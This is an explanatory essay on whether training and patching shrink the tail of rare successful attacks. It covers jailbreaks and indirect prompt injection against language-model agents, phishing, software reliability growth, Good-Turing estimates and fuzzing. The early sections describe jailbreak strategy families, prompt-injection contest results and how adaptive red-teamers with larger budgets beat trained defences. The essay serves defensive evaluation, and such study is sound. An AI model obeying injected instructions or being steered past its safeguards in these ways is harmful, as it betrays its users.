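# The long tail of successful attacks on people and language models, and whether training shrinks it

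## Why rare attacks may survive after common ones are stopped

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on attacks that succeeded against it, or against an earlier version of it, so that it resists them. Two older practices are similar. Software firms fix the bugs that testers report, and employers send staff simulated phishing emails and teach those who fall for them. In each case, the defender works from attacks that somebody has already found. It is harder to establish whether this also protects against attacks that nobody has found yet.

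Two common attacks on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually not the user, hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. These attacks can do more harm when the model runs an agent, a program that takes actions such as sending emails or executing code. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf) and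 can use what the red-teamers find in adversarial training.

The wording of an attack matters less than its strategy, the idea that makes it work. For example, asking a model to answer as a fictional character is the same strategy whichever character is used. Similarly, a phishing email can be reworded a hundred times and keep the same lure, the story meant to make the reader act. An attack is novel if the defender's training did not include its strategy, so rewording an old strategy does not make an attack novel.

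### The argument and its unstated premise

The case for expecting rare attacks to survive runs as follows.

1. Successful attacks on a large system are many, and some are far more frequent than others.
2. Defenders see the frequent ones first and fix those first.
3. Attackers can choose among the attacks that are left.
4. Therefore some attack keeps working after each round of fixes.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated a version of this with numbers. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which a tester would hit on average once in a billion hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. The defender tests for 10 million hours a year, ten thousand times as much, but has only about a 1% chance of finding the attacker's particular bug in that year. (Anderson printed 10% and said the defender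 would find 100,000 bugs, but his own assumptions give 1% and 10,000, which leaves the defender worse off than he claimed.) In the fuller statistics, the failure rate of such a program falls only in inverse proportion to testing time.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. They argue that vendors can block particular techniques once somebody discovers them, but that "an endless array" of others remains. They give no count to support this, and they concede that nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

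There is decent evidence that some attacks are much more common than others. The largest tenth of the phishing campaigns traced in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) accounted for 89.13% of targeted victims. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted jailbreak dialogues from a red-teaming challenge into seven families, and one family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, made up 51.0% of the dialogues. The families' success rates differed much less, ranging from 9.4% to 17.2% of dialogues. A strategy can evidently be rare because few people try it, even though it works about as well as the popular ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) mined jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, and found that the most common tactics were only a small fraction of all the strategies.

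The claim that defenders fix frequent attacks first is less certain. The biggest phishing campaigns in *Sunrise to Sunset* also outlasted the defences, some staying online for as long as nine months. Campaigns grow big partly by lasting, but the finding still means that defenders can see a common attack and fail to stop it.

The argument's larger weakness is its assumption that fixing one attack leaves the others as they were. Anderson saw that this could be false. If half the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might remove them all at once. He also noted that the security-critical part of a system might be made small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Adversarial training aims for an effect like the new compiler's. Its premise, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes it, is that training on a diverse set of attacks will carry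 over to unseen ones. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a program, a workforce and a language model. That paper's results give some reason for doubt. It found that a carefully tuned protective prompt, a cheaper defence than training, could block a fixed set of attacks, but human and automated attackers easily got round it.

Even if rare attacks survive, they may not matter much. *The worst truism in information security* disputes the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. It argues that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it pays, whether or not vulnerabilities remain. That seems right. Some attack will almost certainly still work against any large system, so it is more useful to measure how much an attacker must spend to find it.

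### Three different tails

Writers on the subject use "tail" to mean at least three things. If 1% of attacks on a system succeed, one strategy in a hundred may work every time while the rest never do, every attack may work on one try in a hundred, or one employee in a hundred may fall for every attack while the others fall for none. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 1% in all three cases, but the remedies are very different.

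The tail over strategies consists of the many strategies that each account for few successes. It is hard to measure because many successful attacks can share one strategy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least robust. On every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of attacks that worked. They may still have been using only a few strategies, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted two wordings of one strategy as two successes.

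The tail over attempts concerns a single attack with a small chance of success on each try. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same prompt can meet a refusal many times and then get through. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, fault existing methods for looking at a single output per prompt and so missing this. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

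1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a probability p = 0.001 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in ten tries and 63% in a thousand (1 − 0.999^1000). If the defender halves p, the chance for a thousand tries drops to 39%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by trying two thousand times. A modest cut in p therefore gives little protection when attackers can easily make more tries. This formula assumes that p is the same for every request, but real chances differ. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), average success on five tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% after 25, whereas a common p would have given almost 100%.

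The tail over targets is the small group of people, or tasks, that fail repeatedly. *Phishing for Long Tails* (Canham, Posey and colleagues, 2021) applied the phrase "long tail" to employees, contrasting "repeat clickers" with "protective stewards", who never fail a phishing test and habitually report the emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern in a larger dataset, which followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who had clicked in one campaign clicked in their next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most of that repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees. They estimate the effect of the earlier click itself, together with the lesson that followed it, at about 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Where lasting differences produce the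 tail, technical protection may help the people most at risk more than a wider range of training lures would.

### Shrinking the tail or shifting it

Suppose a defender logs 1,000 successful attacks in a year. Five strategies account for 900 of them, and the other 100 each used a different strategy. The defender trains against the five common strategies until none of them works, then replays the year's attacks. The 100 rare attacks still succeed, so the number of successes falls by 90%.

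That figure is correct and may be quite useful, since many attackers copy what worked before. But it doesn't cover attackers who notice that a favourite strategy has stopped working and switch to another. We also can't conclude from the log that the hundred rare strategies are weak. A strategy that succeeded once may have failed ten thousand times, or someone may have tried it only once.

The evidence still lacks a test with an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence or sees the results of earlier attempts and changes the attack accordingly. The attacker also needs a fixed budget of tries, hours or dollars per target. Training shrinks the tail if this attacker succeeds less often on the same budget, and shifts it if the known attacks stop working but the attacker succeeds as often as before by other means. The last column of the table is invented to show what each outcome would look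 like.

| | Successes when last year's attacks are replayed | Successes of an adaptive attacker with the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After training, tail shifted | 100 | 1,000 |
| After training, tail shrunk | 100 | 300 |

Replay gives the same number in both of the lower rows. To tell them apart, a tester has to run adaptive attacks on the system before and after training, with equal budgets, and compare the results.

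CAISI's experiment shows that replaying known attacks can greatly understate a model's vulnerability to new ones. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers develop attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. CAISI reports no equally determined attack on the older model. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the newer model was harder to break, so the result doesn't establish that the tail shifted.

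Equal attack budgets matter because more effort nearly always helps the attacker. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that success rose smoothly with the computing power spent on the attack, against both adversarially trained and undefended models. A defence that looks strong against a hundred attempts may look weak against ten thousand. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that prompt-injection success rates are declining over time, but that sophisticated attackers given 10 attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. Judging whether that figure shows progress would require the result for earlier models, also at 10 attempts.

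### How people and models differ as targets

A model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless its developer adds a memory, so a thousand failed attacks don't make the next one harder. The company that runs the model may, however, notice the pattern in its logs and close the attacker's account. Copies of a model are also identical, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. Identical copies also help defenders, because a developer who retrains a model can replace every copy the company runs.

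People differ from one another, remember what happened to them and warn their colleagues. Schneier and Raghavan add that a worker who senses something is off can stop and ask the boss, whereas a language model tends to just answer. Warnings can help even when few people give them. In the data of Hydari and colleagues, employees reported only 5.62% of the simulated phishing emails. By the formula for repeated attempts, a message to 100 employees still has a better than 99% chance of drawing at least one report, if they decide independently. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails, so a report may come too late for some, but an early one lets the security team pull the message from every other inbox.

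Memory also makes people harder to study. A tester can save a copy of a model before training and attack that copy again afterward, with the same budget and as often as needed. An employee cannot go back to being untrained, so a phishing study has to compare trained employees with a similar untrained group.

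## How software failure rates fall as bugs are found and fixed

Software is the simplest case, because every customer runs the same code and engineers have long kept records of its failures. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published a study of whether customers should install fixes for bugs in the company's mainframe operating systems that had not yet caused them trouble. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of bugs that caused failures often, and that customers ran into those early. Other bugs cause failures far less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One customer may never see such a bug, but if 5,000 customers run the program all year round, one of them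 will run into it about once a year.

Adams's figures still matter because so few others exist. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most records of software faults leave out how much people used the software. Without that information, it's hard to tell whether a program with few recorded faults has few bugs or few users. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers for machine time. Jones calls the data set tiny but says it is one of the few that are public.

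Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, credit Adams with the first measurement of how slowly testing improves a large program. After t tests, the chance that the next test fails is roughly K/t, where K is a constant for that program, so ten times as much testing makes failures about ten times rarer. The chance that any single bug escapes notice falls much faster, exponentially with testing. The program's overall failure rate falls more slowly because bugs differ so much from one another.

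### From one bug to a whole program

Suppose that testers meet a certain bug r times per hour on average, so that its mean time to failure is 1/r hours. Suppose also that they draw their inputs at random from an unchanging mix, that they fix each bug the first time it causes a failure, and that a fix leaves all other bugs as they were. The chance that the bug survives t hours of testing is then

e^(−rt).

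A surviving bug causes r failures per hour, and a dead one causes none. On average, then, the bug contributes r·e^(−rt) failures per hour after t hours of testing. Adding up all N bugs gives the expected failure rate of the program:

F(t) = r₁·e^(−r₁t) + r₂·e^(−r₂t) + … + r_N·e^(−r_N·t).

Very common bugs add little to this sum, because testers have almost certainly removed them. Very rare bugs also add little, because they hardly ever cause a failure. The worst bugs lie in between. The derivative of r·e^(−rt) with respect to r is (1 − rt)·e^(−rt), which is zero at r = 1/t, so after 1,000 hours the most troublesome bugs are those that testers meet about once in 1,000 hours. Such a bug contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no bug can contribute more. Hence

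F(t) ≤ N/(e·t).

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. To apply it, an engineer needs to know how many bugs the program started with, but not how rare each one is. A program that started with 1,000 bugs should, after 10,000 hours of testing and fixing, fail at most once every 27 hours on average.

The actual failure rate may be far below the bound, and how far depends on the spread of the bugs' rates. If every bug has the same rate r, then F(t) = N·r·e^(−rt), and the failure rate falls exponentially. It equals the bound only at t = 1/r, and then falls increasingly far below it.

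Now suppose that the rates range evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that as many bugs have rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000 hours as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Let K be the number of bugs in each stretch of the scale over which the rate grows by a factor of e. A narrow band of rates from r to r + dr then holds (K/r)·dr bugs, and the sum becomes

F(t) = ∫ r·(K/r)·e^(−rt) dr = K·∫ e^(−rt) dr ≈ K/t.

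The factor r cancels because bugs that appear half as often each add half as much to the failure rate, but there are twice as many of them. The approximation holds after testers have had time to find the most common bugs and before they have had time to find the rarest.

In an invented example, two programs start with 1,000 bugs each. In the first, testers encounter each bug at a rate of once per 1,000 hours. In the second, the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from once per 100 hours to once per 100 million hours, which makes K about 72.

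| Hours of testing | Equal rates: bugs left | Equal rates: failures per 1,000 hours | Varied rates: bugs left | Varied rates: failures per 1,000 hours | Bound: failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 724 | – |
| 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 792 | 72 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 625 | 7.2 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 458 | 0.72 | 3.7 |

The program with equal rates is almost certainly free of bugs after 10,000 hours of testing. In the program with varied rates, testers cut failures a thousandfold in 100,000 hours, but 458 bugs remain. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about 167 more.

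In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson omits the factor r in front of each term of the sum. Without it, the sum gives the number of bugs left, which falls much more slowly than K/t, as the table shows. He includes the factor in his appendix and gets the right result.

K/t cannot hold for every program, because it fails when all bugs have equal rates. But Brady and colleagues argue that large, well-tested programs come close to it. They reason that testing has already reduced any excess of common bugs, and any excess of extremely rare ones goes unseen, so the rates of the bugs testers can still find are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

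### What the law implies for an attacker

An attacker who searches a program for *a* hours, in the same way as its testers, can expect to find *a*·*K*/*t* bugs that the testers missed. If the defender doubles the testing, the attacker finds half as many bugs for the same effort, so in this sense finding and fixing bugs does shrink the tail. But for each further halving, the defender must do as much additional testing as they have already done in total.

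Anderson used the law to argue that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. If the code makes everyone's search five times faster, the attacker's a hours become equivalent to 5a and the defender's t hours to 5t, so their ratio stays the same. The argument would apply to any tool that speeds up both sides, but only in the long run. When someone publishes a new kind of attack, whoever can check a program for it first has a temporary advantage, and vendors take time to test and ship fixes.

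A more serious problem is that attackers may not search in the same way as testers. Brady and colleagues describe an experience familiar to software firms, in which a team tests a program until failures become rare, then hands it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The team's tests covered only some of the ways to use the program, and elsewhere bugs are as common as when testing began. In their mathematical model, testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests applied, which they call a version of Murphy's law. A low failure rate in the team's own tests is therefore a poor guide to how the program will perform for someone who uses it differently.

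Finding flaws also depends on motivation. Anderson reports that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at it than the people who attack a product after its release. In his example, the broadcaster Sky-TV began encrypting the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

### Paddy and Brian

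The million-bug program described earlier comes from Anderson's story about Paddy and Brian. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian works for the British Army and has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job, so he has only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has 10,000,000 hours because he has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments.

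The corrected figures follow from a short calculation, in which each of the million bugs has a mean time to failure of a billion hours:

- All bugs together: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 per hour, or one bug every 1,000 hours.
- Paddy in a year: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 bug.
- Brian in a year: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 bugs.
- Chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug: 1 − e^(−10,000,000/1,000,000,000) = 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

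Anderson's printed figures, 100,000 bugs and 10%, would be about right if Brian had 100,000,000 hours a year, so a zero is probably missing somewhere. The error also affects his next claim, that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have found nine more. On the stated inputs, Brian still has only a 9.5% chance of having found any particular bug after ten years, and he will probably know of just one of Paddy's ten.

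Paddy has the advantage because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the particular bug that Paddy has. If there are N bugs, each found at a rate of r per hour, finding any one of them takes 1/(N·r) hours on average, and finding a given one takes 1/r hours. Brian therefore has to work N times as long as Paddy, or a million times as long in this example.

The story also depends on every bug being equally rare. Brian's 10,000,000 hours are a hundredth of the time a typical bug takes to appear, so a year of his work lowers the number of bugs Paddy can expect to find the next year from 1 to 0.99. The defender does much better under K/t, where a second year of equal effort would halve the failure rate. Real programs tend to have some common bugs too. If just five bugs accounted for half of all failures, Brian would almost certainly remove them within a week, and Paddy could expect to find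 half as many bugs.

### Three ways out

Anderson considered three ways in which a defender might escape this trap.

If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, there are 10,000 dangerous bugs and Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find one. Anderson thought this would make only a slight difference, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or swap information with other attackers. Brian's chance of having found the same dangerous bug is still 1%. But his disadvantage has shrunk from a factor of a million to ten thousand, and an attacker who has to recruit 100 people is easier to notice.

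A single fix may also remove a whole class of bugs, as with the compiler that eliminates stack overflows. Paddy's search takes 2,000 hours instead of 1,000 if half of the dangerous bugs belong to the class, and 100,000 hours if 99% do. Such a fix removes even bugs that nobody has found, which ordinary patching cannot do. According to Anderson's later paper, the similarity of stack overflows to one another may have helped attackers at first, because one testing program could bombard many systems with unsuitable inputs. It may have helped defenders later, when they built compiler extensions and analysis tools against the whole class.

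Similarity between bugs can also help attackers. Banks had used a kind of cryptographic processor to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at it. The first attacks, which researchers published in late 2000, showed others where to look. They soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The K/t law leaves out both effects because it assumes that finding or fixing one bug doesn't affect the others.

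The third possibility is to make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Brady and colleagues give a rule that shows why this could work. In a uniform program, tests concentrated on one-thousandth of the code do as much for that part as a thousand times as many tests spread over the whole. Brian's 10,000,000 hours of testing gave him a 1% chance of finding Paddy's bug when spread over the whole system, but they would count as 10 billion hours if he spent them on a critical part with a thousandth of the code. That part would start with 1,000 of the million bugs, and the expected number left after a year would be 1,000 × e^(−10), or about 0.05, so it would probably have none.

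According to Anderson, engineers have understood the idea of a minimal critical core since the early 1970s, but he did not expect the big software platforms to adopt it soon. Such a core makes applications harder to write, and platform vendors compete for application developers.

### Whether the bugs run out

The derivation shows what should happen if its assumptions hold. Records from real testing agree with it only roughly.

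Littlewood and Strigini tracked failures during the testing of a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, they estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. At the 130th, after 74,364 units, they estimated it at 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures had grown less than fourfold. If the failure rate had fallen as K/t, both would have grown by the same factor, so this program improved even more slowly than the law predicts. Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen such diminishing returns in their own work. Bishop and Bloomfield reply that the trend cannot continue indefinitely, because in a program with a finite number of bugs, N, the ratio of testing time to the time between failures can never exceed N/e and may eventually fall.

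Bishop and Bloomfield's bound did reasonably well in their own tests. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which contained 31 known faults between them, most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound required. The one result far below it came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. A telephone switch in commercial use sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, but did worse when the operator installed it at new sites, where customers used it differently. For the switch and two other data sets, they assumed that the true number of faults was about one and a half times the number already known, and relying on this guess makes the predictions hard to refute.

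Slow repair also weakens the bound. Citing Adams's study, Anderson reports that IBM fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it. In Bishop and Bloomfield's simple model of delayed fixes, the bound is eight times higher if each bug must cause eight failures before it is fixed.

The spread of rates is the most important thing to measure, but researchers disagree about its shape. Brady and colleagues argue that Adams misread his own tables, and that the correct reading gives the even logarithmic spread at the rarer end, with the number of bugs changing more steeply at the common end. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, favour a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, citing Mullen's finding that this curve fitted Adams's data better than Adams's own formula did.

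Bishop and Bloomfield also give a reason to expect the bell curve. A program reaches a given line of code only if it takes the right turn at each of the many branches along the way. The chance of reaching the line is therefore a product of many separate chances, and such products tend towards a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They checked this on a European Space Agency program with more than 10,000 lines of code, and the failure rates of its known faults were close to the prediction.

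For seven releases of IBM and Stratus software, the standard deviation of this curve, in natural logarithms, ran from 2.56 to 3.51. At a value of 3, the rates of the middle two-thirds of the bugs span a factor of about 400, far from the equal rates in the Paddy and Brian story. The bound also becomes nearly three times tighter. With a bell curve, K rises while testing is finding the common bugs and falls once testing has passed the peak, rather than staying constant. A program tested for long enough should therefore start to improve faster than K/t as its bugs run out.

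It is less clear whether security bugs ever reach that stage. Eric Rescorla studied public vulnerability databases for a 2004 paper and concluded that finding vulnerabilities was depleting the supply of them very slowly. According to Anderson's summary, people found slightly fewer vulnerabilities each year in software of a given age, but the rate might have been constant after allowing for possible bias in the sample. Anderson considered this consistent with the slow growth in reliability that his model predicts.

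However, a constant rate of discovery is weak evidence that the supply of bugs is inexhaustible. More people may be searching each year, or searching with better tools, so they could find the same number of bugs even as fewer remain. New code also brings new bugs. Anderson suggests that vendors may add code just fast enough to offset their fixes to the old code. The product's total number of bugs would then stay level even if the original ones were running out.

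Anderson's comparison of Windows and Linux shows how loosely the law constrains real cases. People were reporting about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each system. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so with equal values of K it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable, but it clearly wasn't. Anderson infers that Linux began with better code or had more effective testers. That may be so, but if K and the effective testing time can both vary to fit the result, the comparison doesn't test the law.

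Rescorla concluded from the slow depletion of bugs that disclosing and fixing one could do more harm than good. Publishing a fix reveals the bug to attackers, and many customers install fixes late or never. If the supply of other bugs is practically unlimited, the fix makes updated systems hardly any safer and leaves the rest trivially easy to attack. Other economists recommended the opposite, that vendors should disclose faster or bear more liability. Anderson observed that most network attacks at the time used bugs for which a fix was already available, so unknown bugs were not yet the main danger for many victims.

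### Defending a program that still has bugs

Anderson concluded from the story of Paddy and Brian that attack is easier than defence. *The worst truism in information security* judges a defence by what it costs to break. It gives reasons to doubt Anderson's conclusion even if every figure in the story is right, and lists several measures that help while the bugs remain.

Some of them limit what an attacker gains from a bug. A sandbox, which confines a program to a small set of permitted actions, forces an attacker to find a second bug to get out. If that bug is as easy to find as the first, Paddy needs 2,000 hours instead of 1,000, which would not stop him for long. But the code that enforces the sandbox can be small, which makes it a good candidate for the concentrated testing described above. With password hashing, the system stores only a scrambled form of each password, so an attacker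 who gets in steals something less useful.

Detection changes the contest more. Paddy can search for bugs unseen on his own copy of the program, but he has to break into the army's computer to use them. Suppose that monitoring catches one in five of his intrusions, and that Brian then fixes the bug involved. Each bug gives Paddy five intrusions on average, including the one that exposes him, so each intrusion takes an average of 200 hours of searching. If monitoring catches half of his intrusions, the average rises to 500 hours. Detection also shows Brian which bug Paddy was using, which a year of testing had only a 1% chance of finding.

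The essay reverses the old saying, arguing that with good monitoring it is the attacker who must avoid every mistake. It also concedes that the approach depends on judging opponents correctly. A defender who prepares for amateurs will be in trouble if the attacker is Russian military intelligence. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, so the essay recommends measuring that difficulty by red-teaming instead of guessing.

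## Estimating the vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet

The formulas for a program's failure rate depend on how many bugs it started with or how much their rates vary, and developers rarely know either. Another method needs only a record of the finds so far. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to judge how much a survey of species has missed.

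### The bugs that turn up once

Suppose that users send in 500 bug reports. Twenty bugs appear in exactly one report each, and every other known bug appears in at least two. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new bug is

f₁/n = 20/500 = 4%,

where f₁ is the number of bugs seen exactly once and n is the number of reports.

This is because only the 20 reports describe a bug that appears in none of the other 499. A report picked at random therefore had a 20 in 500 chance of being new to someone who had read all the others, and the next report to arrive has almost the same chance of being new.

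If bug i accounts for a share pᵢ of all reports, the probability that none of n reports concern it is (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected share of future reports that concern unseen bugs is therefore the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^n over all bugs. The expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). This exponent is smaller by one, so f₁/n is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

The 4% is a share of future reports, so it doesn't give the number of bugs left. It could come from 40 bugs that each account for one report in 1,000, or from 40,000 bugs that each account for one in a million.

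The estimate is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however the bugs' rates vary. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42·√(ln 80/n) of the true value, where n is the number of reports. For 500 reports that is 23 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 27%. The typical error is probably only a point or two, but guaranteeing that it is within four points would take about 16,000 reports.

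Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose f₁/n as a guide to whether a program is ready for release. They call it an upper bound on the risk to users, but this is true only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate after 50 reports was 8.09% and the average true risk was 7.65%, but the estimate was below the true risk in 43% of the simulated samples. The estimate also applies only to the program in its current state. A bug that crashes the program at sign-in hides any bugs further on, so developers need new reports after they fix it.

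### Fuzzing as a survey of species

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats it as ecological fieldwork, in which each input is a specimen and each path through the program's code is a species. Crashes are usually too rare to measure progress by, but paths are plentiful. A path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species, so if nothing has crashed yet, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

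He ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and saw no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated total of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
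| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, which is a poor guide to how rare new paths are. At 12 hours this time was 18 minutes, and at 24 hours it was 31 seconds, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer. The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier.

The last column uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which puts the number of unseen species at about f₁²/(2·f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. At 12 hours f₂ was 70, which gives about 1,430 missing paths. This estimate was less reliable. The estimated total fell by more than a thousand over the next 12 hours, to about 5,200, which was lower than the 5,392 paths AFL later found.

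AFL builds on inputs that have already opened new paths, so its choices aren't purely random. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that they became more accurate as inputs accumulated. Early estimates could be badly wrong. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, he projected that AFL would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. He attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive choice of inputs. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could also outpace such projections.

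The estimates also cover only the inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its rules for altering them. A different fuzzer might reach code that AFL never would.

### What the next bug costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the computing needed for new finds rises. They ran two fuzzers for more than four years of processor time on programs that included 263 from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities and six other open-source programs. Runs lasted six hours on the first two sets and at least 96 hours on the third, and they repeated each run four to 20 times. They only simulated the use of more machines, dividing all the times in a run by the number of machines, as if the machines shared every discovery instantly.

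Each doubling of the number of machines led to roughly the same number of new discoveries. On the benchmark programs, a linear fit to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97% to 99% of the variation in vulnerabilities found. On three of the six other programs, progress slowed even more sharply, as measured by the number of inputs AFL kept to build on.

This fits the K/t law, under which the total number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of testing time, and Böhme and Falk's explanation is similar. Any one bug goes from almost certainly missed to almost certainly found within a few doublings of testing time. If the rates at which testing finds the bugs vary widely enough, each doubling reveals about as many new bugs as the last. The pattern does not hold if all bugs are equally rare.

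In Böhme and Falk's illustration, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find five more. Böhme and Falk say an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, would have about a 15% chance of finding one. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

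Finding known bugs again took little computing time. One machine exposed the benchmark flaws in 5 hours 40 minutes, and the researchers calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute. The second figure isn't independent evidence, because they got it by dividing the single-machine times by 512.

Each new bug takes more effort to find for someone who keeps using the same fuzzer. Security researchers who commented on the findings pointed out that a better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to reach a bug by orders of magnitude. An attacker with a new method may therefore easily find bugs in a program where the defender's fuzzer has almost stopped finding any.

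### How often two people find the same flaw

Another way to estimate what remains is to compare two searches. Suppose one tester finds 50 bugs, another finds 40, and 10 bugs are on both lists. The second tester found a fifth of the first tester's bugs. If the second tester was equally likely to find any bug in the program, those 40 are also about a fifth of the total, so the program has about 200. Together the testers found 80, so about 120 remain. This is the capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

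Two studies from 2017 measured this kind of overlap for security flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's developer doesn't know about. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris searched developers' records for flaws that two separate parties had reported.

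| | Private stock of exploits (RAND) | Reports to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207, from 2002 to 2016 | 2,679, from 2009 to 2017 |
| Software | about 60% closed-source, mainly Microsoft's | Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL |
| What counted as overlap | an outsider found the flaw and made it public | a second party reported the flaw, usually before the fix came out |
| Overlap within three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
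| Overlap within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

Across all four products, 340 of the 2,679 flaws (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. RAND's rate rose to only 40% over the full 14 years, according to CyberScoop. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter survived for a decade or longer and another quarter for less than 18 months.

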